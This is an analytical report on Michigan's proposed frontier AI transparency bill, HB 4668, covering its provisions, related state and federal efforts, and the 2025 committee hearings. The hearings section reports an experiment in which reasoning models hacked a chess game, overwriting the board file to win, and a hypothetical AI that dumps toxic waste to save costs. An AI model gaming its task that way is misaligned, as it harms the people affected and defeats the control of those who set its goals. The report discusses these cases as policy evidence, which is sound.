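# Michigan's House Bill 4668 and the debate over state regulation of frontier AI

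## Background: how frontier AI bills reached the states, 2024 to June 2025

House Bill 4668, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act, is a proposed Michigan law on the safety of the most powerful AI systems. State Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport, introduced it on 24 June 2025. It would make the largest AI developers publish and follow safety plans and pay outside auditors to check that they do. The bill has not become law. LegiList's tracking page, *HB 4668*, lists it in a House committee, with its latest action on 19 March 2026.

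These bills target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such a model is trained on a large and varied body of text, code and images, and can then write, program, analyse or plan without separate training for each task. Because the most capable models keep changing, a statute needs a proxy for capability that a court can measure. Legislators have mostly chosen the amount of computing power used to develop a model, or its cost. HB 4668 uses the term "foundation models" and applies only to developers whose spending on computing power exceeds a set level.

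The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) addresses far larger harms than the deepfakes and deceptive campaign material that had occupied the state's legislators until then. It covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists are the release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack that a model conducts or assists, and conduct by a model, with limited human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The worry about weapons and cyberattacks is mostly that a model could give an unskilled attacker an expert's help, but the last kind of harm could happen without any attacker. Anna Liz Nichols reported for the news site Michigan Advance that Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment gave legislators the example of an AI system that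 is told to make a factory more efficient and works out that it can save on waste management by discharging toxic waste into a river, though nobody told it to do so.

AI companies began writing their own rules before any state did. Anthropic published its first "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI followed with a "preparedness framework". *The State of State AI Law*, an analysis by Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says these policies usually describe the levels of risk that a company thinks its models might pose and the mitigations it plans for them. The policies work as if-then commitments. A company tests a model for, say, the ability to help build a biological weapon, and if the result crosses a threshold set in advance, it promises stronger safeguards before going further. Many developers also publish a "model card" with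 each release, with technical details, benchmark scores and safety test results. In mid-2025 no law required any of this. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that practice varied between companies, and that developers were inconsistent about what model cards contained, when they published them and whether they published them at all.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the first attempt to make such precautions legally binding. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, no earlier state or national bill had dealt specifically with extreme risks from frontier models. Supporters argued that California should act if Congress would not. Most of the disputes that followed still shape the debate over state regulation.

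SB 1047 would have made developers liable under a new statute if their models caused or "materially enabled" critical harms. Under the second term, a company could have faced a claim over an attack that someone else carried out with its model. That legal risk is hard to price and even harder to insure.

The bill would also have required developers to build in a "full shutdown" capability. This is a demanding but understandable engineering task for a company that runs its model on its own servers. It is much less clear what the requirement means for open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and cannot switch off copies on other people's machines.

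Cloud computing providers would have had to monitor their customers' AI development. Critics objected that this was surveillance, and that it could have given some of the largest cloud companies, which build AI models themselves, business information about their competitors.

The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million. Critics objected that a fixed threshold would become outdated. It might come to cover routine models as computing grew cheaper, and it would miss small models that developed dangerous abilities through more efficient training. The first objection looks weaker than the second, because a model had to meet both conditions and cheaper computing would tend to push the cost of training a routine model below $100 million. But the cost condition would also have exempted a dangerous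 model that was cheap to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, giving reasons close to that second complaint. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider where a system was used, for example whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not cite liability, one of the most controversial parts of the bill, as a reason. Newsom accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

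### From liability to disclosure

The next round of bills dropped liability but kept a size threshold, so they addressed the industry's objections better than the governor's. In July 2025, Phillips-Robins and Singer singled out three of these bills: HB 4668, New York's RAISE Act and a reworked California bill, SB 53. They attribute the turn towards transparency partly to the controversy over SB 1047. All three bills covered developers rather than individual models, but they still selected developers by spending or computing power. Newsom's point about small, dangerous models therefore applies to the Michigan bill almost as well as it did to SB 1047.

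Disclosure laws appealed to legislators who had watched SB 1047 fail. They require leading companies to produce documents that they mostly write already, so the companies can't easily argue that the burden is intolerable. Each developer chooses its own tests and limits, so the state doesn't have to settle scientific questions that experts still dispute. The law makes the developers' promises compulsory and public, and Michigan's version also opens them to an outside check. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, later listed HB 4668 among several state bills that showed an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks.

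A drawback of HB 4668 is that it gives people injured by an AI-assisted attack no new right to sue the developer. Instead, the attorney general could seek fines from a developer that failed to publish its plan, follow it or commission its audit, and could ask a court to halt activities that posed an imminent critical risk. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) therefore overstated the bill's effect when it reported that Michigan could become the first state to make technology companies "liable for preventing cyberattacks". The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, did not retreat as far as HB 4668, since it kept a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster.

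### The federal moratorium

While these bills were taking shape, Congress was considering whether to stop states from enforcing AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Donald Trump's large tax and spending bill. GBH's *Trump is trying to ban states from regulating AI* (2025) reported that one section would have blocked states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, with some exceptions. In a letter of protest, the Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (2025) quoted the core of the provision: "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" on the subject. Congress normally preempts, or overrides, state rules by putting a federal rule in their place. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025)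 objected that there was no federal framework to replace the state AI rules.

Supporters of the moratorium feared a patchwork in which a company would have to satisfy dozens of different state laws. Technology companies lobbied for it, arguing that they needed room to develop advanced models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the provision to bind states that wanted federal broadband money. Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision* reported that this change persuaded the Senate parliamentarian to let the provision stay in the bill. Her decision mattered because a budget bill of this type can pass the Senate by a simple majority only if its provisions concern spending or revenue.

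Opposition to the proposed moratorium crossed party lines. Representative Doris Matsui counted 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers against it in *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025). Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, a Democrat, signed a joint letter on 16 May with colleagues from conservative states including Arkansas, Tennessee and Utah.

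On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, in a session that had begun the day before; Phillips-Robins and Singer place the vote in June. The margin understates support for the idea, because a compromise on a shorter ban had just collapsed and even Cruz then voted to remove the provision. Lightner had introduced HB 4668 one week earlier, when Congress might still have made it unenforceable, or at least forced Michigan to choose between the law and its broadband money.

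After the vote, two Michigan legislators, Democrat Penelope Tsernoglou and Republican Matthew Bierlein, wrote to the state's members of Congress on 7 July to oppose any revival of the ban. The two had sponsored bills against sexual deepfakes, which had passed the Michigan House in April by 104 votes to 1 (Michigan House Democrats, *Tsernoglou Looks for Answers on Concerning AI Language in Federal Bill*, 2025). State AI laws therefore had bipartisan support in Lansing, though that support had formed around deepfakes rather than frontier AI. The announcement of the letter does not mention Lightner.

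### Lightner and the origin of the bill

Lightner came to AI regulation from criminal justice. *Spotlight On Representative Sarah Lightner* (Gullett, 2026) reports that she worked as a paralegal in criminal defence and family law before her election, served as a Jackson County commissioner and runs a small crop farm with her husband. She chairs the House Judiciary Committee, the first to receive HB 4668.

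Her background shows most clearly in the other AI bill she introduced the same day, HB 4667, which would create three new felonies for crimes involving AI. According to the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025), the first would carry a mandatory eight years in prison for anyone who possesses or develops an AI system with the intent to use it for another crime. Lightner's example was a grandmother who loses thousands of dollars to a caller using an AI-generated copy of her granddaughter's voice. Prosecutors could already charge the caller with fraud, she said, but no part of Michigan's criminal law fully covered the use of AI as a weapon. She called AI "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty", according to *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, a report by the Lansing news service MIRS.

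Those remarks concern HB 4667. It is less clear why she also took up catastrophic risk. In both news reports of the first hearing, the arguments for HB 4668 come from two outside witnesses, Kroth and Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a policy group in Washington. The most likely explanation is that she saw the bills as a pair, one for people who misuse AI and one for the companies that build it, but she is not on record as saying so.

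No public document identifies who drafted HB 4668. The official summary, the House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), describes the provisions but not their source. There are signs that the bill shares language with others. *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* (2025) pointed to many similarities with the RAISE Act, and both bills use the $100 million spending level and the thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion. SB 53 is a less likely source, since Wiener proposed its transparency requirements about two weeks after Lightner's bill appeared. LegiPlex's database page *Michigan House Bill HB4668* groups the bill with those two and with an HB 3506 on "artificial intelligence safety", apparently from Illinois. But the page mislabels the other three as Michigan bills, and an automatic match is weak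 evidence of a shared draft.

The Secure AI Project is an obvious candidate to have helped draft Michigan's bill, but the evidence makes this only plausible. Doris spoke for the bill at its first hearing, and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* names "Secure AI" among those whose recommendations and requests went into amendments to an Illinois bill in 2026.

A critical article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, traced Lightner's two bills to a different source, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. ICLE's *AI Bills in Michigan House Follow Heavy-Handed and Punitive Regulatory Approach* excerpts the article. Biden's order also required developers of very large models to report on safety tests. But those reports went to the federal government, whereas HB 4668 calls for publication and a yearly audit, and the felonies in HB 4667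 did not come from the order.

The bill also had less documented bipartisan support than its press coverage suggested. Bloomberg Government called it a "bipartisan bill" on 11 July 2025, but the text names only Lightner, and BillTrack50's *MI HB4668* lists a single sponsor. The legislative record shows no Democratic vote for it by that date. Kelly Breen, a Democrat, had a friendly exchange with Lightner at the first hearing, but it was about HB 4667, and Breen mainly suggested that eight years in prison was a long sentence for a prank call.

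The bill won Democratic votes two months later, on 10 September, when the Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 0 to report it, with six Republicans and four Democrats in favour, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025). The endorsement was limited, because the committee recommended transferring HB 4668 to the Committee on Communications and Technology rather than passing it. In the same batch of reports, it recommended that the House pass a mental health bill.

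## What the bill would require: the text of June 2025

HB 4668 is a short bill of seven sections. The Judiciary Committee passed it on without amendment in September 2025, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025), so that year's debate was about the text Lightner introduced in June. Several published summaries misstate that text, including which companies the bill covers and how large a disaster it addresses.

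### Which developers the bill covers

The duties apply to a "large developer", meaning a company that meets two conditions. It must have developed a foundation model using at least $5 million worth of computing power, and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models using at least $100 million worth in total. Salaries and data do not count. The bill values computing power at the US market price of cloud computing when the developer used it, so a company can't avoid the threshold by showing that its own chips cost less to run.

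Some invented developers show how the two tests combine:

| Developer | A model of $5 million or more? | $100 million in 12 months? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new model at $150 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thirty new models at $4 million each | No | Yes ($120 million) | No |
| One $6 million model and little else | Yes | No | No |
| One $6 million model and $95 million of smaller ones, all new | Yes | Yes ($101 million) | Yes |

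CSIS suggests that the lower figure of $5 million was aimed at models like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that purportedly cost only $6 million, although the computing that led up to it seems to have cost far more. On that theory, the $5 million test covers the final model and the $100 million test covers the experiments behind it. That would work only if trial runs count towards the computing power of a developer's "foundation models", and the bill leaves this open.

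Some press reports wrongly suggested that a developer had to meet only one of the two spending tests. MIRS described large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year "or $5 million on one particular model". Nichols wrote of companies that spend $100 million a year "and those that have spent $5 million", which reads like two separate groups. If either test were enough, the bill would cover every developer in the table, including the one with a single $6 million model, which might well be a start-up. Phillips-Robins and Singer correctly treated both tests as required.

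Because of the 12-month window, a company that finished a $150 million model 13 months ago and has trained nothing since is no longer a large developer, even if millions of people still use the model. The bill also does not specify whether a parent company and its subsidiaries count as one developer.

Once the bill covers a company, it also covers that company's smaller models. The company may exclude models that pose a limited critical risk, but its protocol has to explain how it excludes them.

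### Critical risk and the missing zeros

The bill's central term is "critical risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work will cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through the weapons, cyberattacks or criminal conduct described earlier. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it, so a model that has never left the company's servers can pose a critical risk, for instance because thieves might copy its weights.

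For conduct by the model itself, the test is whether a person who did the same thing would commit a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would have to imagine a human in the model's place, including that person's state of mind, and the bill contains no guidance on how to do so.

Under another clause, harm that a person inflicts with a model's help counts "only if" the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely. If a terrorist got nothing from a chatbot beyond the contents of a school chemistry book, the resulting harm would presumably not count. The drafting is clumsy, however, because the clause makes sense only as a limit on the other three items in a list of incidents, yet it appears as the fourth item, and any one item is enough. A cyberattack that a model merely assists, for example, already qualifies under the second item.

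Several summaries of the bill misstate its damage figure. The Michigan Legislature printed it in full, as $1,000,000,000.00. The House Fiscal Agency, whose analysis is the official guide for House members, gave it as $1.0 million, a thousand times too low. Nichols and *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* gave $100 million. MIRS reported the figure correctly, though it misstated the coverage test. One ransomware attack on a mid-sized company can cost more than $1 million, so at the Fiscal Agency's figure developers would have to plan for fairly ordinary crime, and the bill would be far more intrusive than the one Lightner introduced.

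### The protocol and the 90-day reports

A large developer must "produce, implement, follow, and conspicuously publish" a safety and security protocol. The protocol must describe twelve matters in detail, where they apply. The most important are the thresholds at which the developer would consider a critical risk intolerable, and what it will do if a model crosses one. The developer must also describe how it tests for critical risks, and how those tests account for ways a model could later turn out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing. For example, the model might evade its developer's control, or someone might modify it, run it with more computing power or use it to create another model.

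Other items cover the decision to release a risky model, security against intruders and the developer's own staff, the safeguards in place and how the developer judges their effectiveness, and emergency response.

The bill sets no minimum standard for any of this. A developer could choose a threshold so high that no model would plausibly reach it. The developer must publish "any justification" for its thresholds, which suggests that it may have none. The bill requires developers to "follow" their protocols, so a company that breaks its own published promise breaks the law. That gives its lawyers a reason to promise little. The requirement of detail and the yearly audit, which must list passages too unclear to check, work against this incentive, but neither prevents a developer from making a clear but weak promise.

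Developers may also change their protocols, but they must publish any material change within 30 days after making it. A company could therefore relax a threshold, release a model under the new one and tell the public afterwards. The developer also sets the conditions for such changes, which the protocol must state.

The developer must publish a transparency report at least once every 90 days, covering the period from 120 days to 30 days before publication. If a developer publishes exactly every 90 days, the reports leave no gaps, and the public learns of reported events one to four months after they happen.

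The report gives the conclusions of any risk assessments the developer made under its protocol. For each type of critical risk, the developer must also assess whichever of its models would be the most dangerous without safeguards, "whether deployed or not", if circumstances have changed since the previous period. This is one of the bill's more demanding provisions because companies often have more capable models in the laboratory than any they sell. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted in July 2025 that no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally.

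If the developer has deployed or modified a model that would, without safeguards, be riskier than any it already had in use, the developer must explain in the report how and why it decided to deploy the model and which protections it added. "Deploy" includes a company's own use of a model, except where that use is reasonably necessary to develop the model or to evaluate it or other models. On the most natural reading, a company that uses its newest model to work on its ordinary business software has deployed it, even if no customer sees it.

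Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, and keep the full version for at least five years so that the attorney general can inspect it on request. They must also keep records of their critical-risk tests for five years, in enough detail for qualified outsiders to repeat them. Knowingly false or materially misleading statements in any of these documents are themselves violations.

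### The yearly audit

At least once a year, a large developer must retain "a reputable third-party auditor". The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, since the bill provides no other funding. The auditor must employ or contract someone with expertise in corporate compliance and someone with technical expertise in the safety of foundation models. An accounting firm working with a specialist AI testing organisation would meet this requirement. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pairing for companies that want more than a minimal review.

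The developer must then give the auditor access to everything it produced to comply with the act, including test records, and to any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. That could extend to internal messages about a release or interviews with staff. It would include the model itself only if the auditor needed it to check compliance.

The auditor reports whether the developer complied with its protocol, where the protocol was too unclear to tell, and whether the auditor believes the developer broke the rules on false statements, publication and redaction. The House Fiscal Agency describes the last of these too broadly, as covering all the transparency requirements. The bill does not expressly require the auditor to check that the 90-day reports came out on time or that the developer kept its test records. Phillips-Robins and Singer's description of an audit of compliance with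 "the law" is too broad for the same reason.

The developer must publish the audit report within 90 days of its completion. The auditor may redact it first, under the same rules as the developer. The bill sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

This is a compliance audit, which is easily confused with a model evaluation, in which testers probe the AI system to find out what it can do. Suppose a protocol commits a company to asking each new model 200 questions about dangerous viruses and holding back any model that answers more than 150 correctly. The auditor would check that the company asked the questions, recorded the score honestly and obeyed the limit. An evaluator would question the model directly, perhaps with much harder questions. Homewood and colleagues also distinguish an adequacy review, in which reviewers assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. In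 this example, they would ask whether 200 questions are enough and why the limit is 150. HB 4668 requires neither an evaluation nor an adequacy review, so a company that faithfully follows a poor protocol can get a clean report. CSIS therefore gives the wrong impression when it lists the Michigan bill among those with mandatory third-party model evaluations.

A compliance audit still has some value. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that employees perform better when they expect an audit and sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. By May 2025 Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews voluntarily. Audits also carry risks, because the reviewer learns where a company is weak. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a misconfiguration during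 a security compliance review and later used it to access customer data from the bank Capital One.

The bill does little to ensure the auditor's independence, requiring only that the auditor be "reputable" and "third-party." The phrase "financially disinterested" appears in the list of things a protocol must describe, but it does not apply to the auditor. A developer could hire a firm that depends on it for other business, or replace one that was too critical. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend three safeguards that the bill lacks: mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms.

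Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to evaluate a company's systems and practices against regulations and industry best practice, as well as its own policies. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Under the Michigan bill, an audit report could be three months old when published.

### Fines, court orders and whistleblowers

Only the attorney general could enforce the main duties. If a company broke the rules on protocols, reports, records or audits, a court could impose a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, order the company to comply, or both. The court could consider how severe the violation was and whether it led, or could have led, to a disaster. The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a report published sixty days late would be one violation or sixty. If it is one, the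 maximum fine is 1 per cent of what a company must spend on computing to fall under the act.

The attorney general's power to seek a court order against an "imminent critical risk" is potentially much stronger, because it applies even if the company has followed every rule. Phillips-Robins and Singer are right that the bill does not restrict deployment, but such an order could do so in an emergency. The attorney general would, however, have difficulty learning of the risk in time. The public reports arrive at least a month late, and the bill neither gives the attorney general an express right to the underlying test records nor creates an office with the expertise to read them. An early warning would most likely have to come from an employee.

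The employee protections are weaker than the rest of the bill. A developer may not dismiss, threaten or otherwise penalise an employee for reporting a critical risk to a federal or state authority, unless the employee knows the report is false. "Employee" includes corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. An employee who suffers retaliation has 90 days to sue for damages, legal costs and reinstatement. If the company retaliated before the report was made, the employee must also prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that the report was coming. The House Fiscal Agency says this standard means showing that a claim is highly probable, which is more than an ordinary civil case requires.

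These provisions come almost word for word from Michigan's *Whistleblowers' Protection Act* (1980), which has the same 90-day limit, standard of proof and maximum fine of $500. HB 4668 would apply that fine to companies that spend at least $100 million on computing, and its million-dollar fines do not cover retaliation. The bill adds protection for people who report a danger when nobody has broken a law, since the 1980 act covers only actual or suspected violations.

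Developers would also have to run an internal channel for anonymous warnings, send monthly updates to the people who use it, and share the warnings every quarter with directors and officers who have no conflict of interest. But the ban on retaliation covers only reports to public authorities. If managers guessed who had raised a concern through the internal channel and retaliated, the employee would have no claim under the bill unless they were also about to go to the government.

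### What the text leaves out

HB 4668 requires each developer to describe in its protocol when and to whom it will report incidents. The developer must then follow that protocol, but it could choose very narrow conditions for reporting. The bill sets no deadline for reporting incidents, although other states' frontier AI bills do.

The bill does not exempt open-source models either. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so a company that publishes a large model's weights has the same duties as one that keeps them private. The Michigan Chamber's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) warned of legal uncertainty for businesses that use open-source tools in good faith. Those businesses would have no duties under the bill unless they met both spending tests themselves.

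The bill does not require any link between a developer and Michigan. MichiganVotes, in a summary it labels as experimental AI analysis, and the critical Mackinac Center article both say the bill concerns AI developers "in Michigan", but those words are not in the text. Read literally, the bill covers a company in California or China that has never had a Michigan customer. A Michigan court would still need a legal basis for authority over such a company, which the bill leaves judges to determine. The Mackinac Center article also predicted class actions over breaches of the bill's requirements, though the text gives a right to sue only to the attorney general and to employees who suffer retaliation.

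Only the legislature could adjust the thresholds. The dollar figures are not tied to inflation or to the price of computing, and no official may extend the bill to a small developer whose model turns out to be dangerous. CSIS suggests that Michigan adopt a version of a clause that California's legislators considered and dropped. It would let the attorney general propose covering such developers, subject to the legislature's approval. CSIS would then remove the $5 million test.

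The protocol, reporting and audit duties were to begin on 1 January 2026. That date has passed, so unless the legislature chose a new one, companies would have to comply from the day the act took effect.

### One developer's year

Suppose the act takes effect on 1 January, and a hypothetical company, Huron, finished a $150 million model the previous November. Huron must have its protocol on its website from that day. Its first transparency report is due by the end of March. If it publishes on 31 March, the report covers 1 December to 1 March.

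In April Huron finishes a new $120 million model, tests it and finds that it gives much better advice on making biological weapons than the old one. Huron has not released the model, but it still has to include the assessment in its second report, on 29 June.

On 1 June Huron raised its threshold for intolerable biological risk, and on 10 June it released the model, which would have failed under the old threshold. Huron has until 1 July, three weeks after the release, to publish the change. It does not have to explain why it released the model until the third report on 27 September, 109 days after the release. If Huron followed its own conditions for changing the protocol and made no misleading statements, it has broken no rule in the bill.

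In July an engineer uses the anonymous channel to warn that the team skipped one of the promised tests. Huron must update the engineer every month and pass the warning to its directors within the quarter. In September it hires an auditor, who finds the gap in the test records and completes a report on 15 November. The auditor does not have to say whether the new threshold is safe. Huron publishes its fourth transparency report on 26 December and has until 13 February to publish the audit. The attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for the skipped test.

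Huron trains no more models. The following April, a year after finishing its second model, it no longer counts as a large developer, though it still sells both models.

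## The hearings of 2025 and the arguments for and against

The House Judiciary Committee considered HB 4668 at two meetings in 2025. Two policy researchers spoke for the bill at the first, and the Michigan Chamber of Commerce opposed it at the second. The Mackinac Center published a longer criticism that same month. The Chamber and the bill's supporters both favoured federal legislation on AI, so much of their disagreement was about what Michigan should do until Congress passed some.

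### Two meetings

The first hearing almost certainly took place on Wednesday 25 June 2025, the day after Lightner introduced the bill. Both news reports give only the day of the week, but the Michigan House of Representatives recorded a Judiciary Committee meeting on that date, and all three members whose questions MIRS reported attended. By 14 July, *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and ‘critical harm’ measures in Lansing* had quoted Lightner's remarks to Michigan Advance. The testimony can't come from the September meeting, because one of the three questioners, Brian BeGole, missed it.

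The second meeting was on 10 September. The next day the Michigan Chamber announced that it "and others", whom it did not name, had warned that the bill could do more harm than good, both for open-source innovation and for AI safety. The committee voted the same day to transfer the bill, which did not require members to judge that warning.

### The case for acting early

Andrew Doris, the senior policy analyst from the Secure AI Project, based his argument mainly on how fast AI was improving. He told the committee that a few years earlier ChatGPT could not reliably do simple sums, and now AI was winning mathematics competitions. The same problem-solving ability, he said, could help someone carry out a major cyberattack, or make a biological weapon and use it to do the most harm. He said many experts feared "a much scarier place" by "this time next year", and that time to get ahead of the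 danger was running out.

A year later, his warning about hacking looked sound. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, Mythos led the Trump administration, which had set out to deregulate AI, to consider reviewing the most capable models before their release. In June the administration adopted a voluntary scheme instead, but it also issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. MIRS reported a similar warning about biological weapons, that AI was "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, but Mythos is not evidence about that risk.

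Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a Michigan native, was more concerned with what a model might do unprompted. He expected AI to strengthen the state's farming and manufacturing, but he told the committee that some advanced models, when losing at chess, hack the game and delete pieces to win. He said this was almost funny, but would be much less so if the opponent were a healthcare or industrial control system.

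Kroth appears to have been referring to an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published in February 2025. The researchers gave language models access to a computer's command line and told them to beat Stockfish, a chess program that is far stronger than they are. Some models trained to reason step by step, including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, tampered with the game unprompted, for instance by overwriting the file that stored the positions of the pieces. Models without that training, such as GPT-4o, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. MIRS described the opponent as a human rather than a program.

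The experiment supports Kroth's point that a model may pursue a goal by means nobody asked for. It is much weaker evidence that models can cause a catastrophe, because the researchers had already given the models access to the machine that stored the game. Kroth's examples are also much less severe than the harms HB 4668 covers. The bill would cover his example of a factory that discharges waste into a river only if the pollution reached the thresholds for casualties or damage. The examples show how a disaster might start, but the committee had little evidence that the same behaviour could cause harm on that scale.

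The supporters also had to explain why a law was necessary when, as Doris acknowledged, the largest companies already had safety protocols. Nichols reported that he pointed to competition. Safety testing delays a release, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone test. A legal duty on all of them removes the advantage of skipping the tests. The argument is plausible, but neither news report gives an example of a company that had compromised on safety under pressure. Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows that a leading company could still hold a model back in 2026, but it is weak evidence of what its rivals would do.

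HB 4668 would also solve only part of the competition problem. It would punish a company that quietly broke its own protocol to release a model sooner, but rivals could still legally weaken their protocols one after another. They would have to do so publicly, which might embarrass them, and the supporters' case depends heavily on how much that embarrassment would matter.

Doris's last argument was that Congress was too slow and Michigan should not wait for it or for a disaster. This has held up better than the argument about competition. In September 2026, 15 months after the hearing, The Alpena News' *Attorney General Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* reported that Michigan's attorney general and 25 colleagues were still asking Congress to regulate the industry immediately. In June, members of both parties had released a draft federal bill that, according to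 Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

### What the committee asked

Representative Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth replied that the company or developer "can be held accountable". That may be true under existing law, for instance if a victim could prove negligence, but it overstates the liability that Lightner's bills would create. Under HB 4668, a developer that had followed its protocol and met its other duties would owe no fine, however much damage its model did. The felonies in HB 4667 apply only to someone who uses AI in a crime, or who intends to use it to commit a crime or help someone else commit one, so they would not cover a developer whose model acted in a way the developer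 did not expect.

BeGole, also a Republican, asked who would police the companies. Doris pointed to the attorney general and the fines of up to $1 million. He was right about the formal power, but in practice an auditor hired by the developer would make the first check.

Kelly Breen, the Democrat who worried about prank calls, also asked how the legislation could adapt to changing technology. She cited the film *War Games* and Skynet, the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. MIRS does not record an answer. The question was a good one because the legislature would have to pass a new act to change HB 4668's spending thresholds.

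Breen asked about possible conflicts with federal law, because the Trump administration had signalled that it did not want states to regulate AI. The problem was urgent on 25 June, six days before the Senate voted down the moratorium. Doris replied that his group would "definitely support the same bill at the federal level" and that Congress was behind. His answer explained why he wanted Michigan to act, but not whether a Michigan law would survive a conflict with federal law.

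### The spreadsheet and the companion bill

Ted Bolema, a senior fellow at the Mackinac Center, criticised both of Lightner's bills in September 2025. One of his examples was a small business owner who sorts customer data in an Excel spreadsheet. He argued that HB 4667's "absurdly broad" definition of AI would cover the spreadsheet, and that an owner prosecuted for a minor offence could face a further eight years in prison.

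The example has nothing to do with HB 4668. The definition he criticised covers, among other things, "any machine-based system that can process data". HB 4668 has its own, narrower definition of AI and applies only to developers of foundation models that meet its spending tests.

As a criticism of HB 4667, the example is overstated but not silly. Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) creates three felonies:

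| Conduct | Mandatory prison term |
|---|---|
| Possessing, developing, deploying or modifying an AI system with intent to use it to commit another crime | 8 years |
| Developing, deploying or modifying an AI system and using it to commit or attempt another crime | 8 years |
| Designing, distributing, cataloguing or warehousing AI systems for someone else, with intent that they use them to commit a crime | 4 years |

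All three terms come on top of any sentence for the other crime, and the offender can't get parole or probation while serving them. But a prosecutor would have to connect the AI system to the other crime. For example, an owner who keeps customer records in Excel would not face the extra eight years for driving drunk, but might face them for using the same spreadsheet to track false invoices.

Bolema also leaves out that the bill does not count "AI-adjacent technologies" as AI systems. These include search engines and generative software that can't act independently enough of its user to obscure which of them did what. A court might well include spreadsheets, but the bill does not mention them. The exclusion could even undermine Lightner's example of the faked granddaughter's voice, because a voice-cloning program usually does just what its user tells it to.

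Breen's concern about prank calls was close to Bolema's. HB 4667 refers to "another crime" without requiring a serious one, so the extra sentence could be far longer than the sentence for the original offence. Lightner told Breen that the bill was "a starting point". Bolema also complained that the bills punish things that are already illegal. That fits HB 4667, since Lightner accepted that prosecutors could charge her caller with fraud, but not HB 4668, whose main duties, such as publishing a protocol and hiring an auditor, were new to Michigan law.

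### Small firms, relocation, China and lawsuits

Bolema's other objections apply at least partly to HB 4668. He quoted a warning from the International Center for Law and Economics that small and medium-sized firms could face disproportionately high compliance costs when a law defines AI too broadly. Under HB 4668, a firm that uses AI to write advertisements or manage its stock would have no compliance costs, and an AI start-up would have none until its models had used $100 million worth of computing power within a year.

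The trade association NetChoice made a better version of this argument against a Tennessee bill on chatbots. It warned that large AI providers might switch off features in Tennessee to avoid regulation, leaving an accountant in Knoxville without tools that a bigger competitor could build for itself. This danger is smaller with HB 4668 because the bill regulates a company's safety procedures rather than particular features, so it is unclear whether a developer could escape it by switching something off in Michigan.

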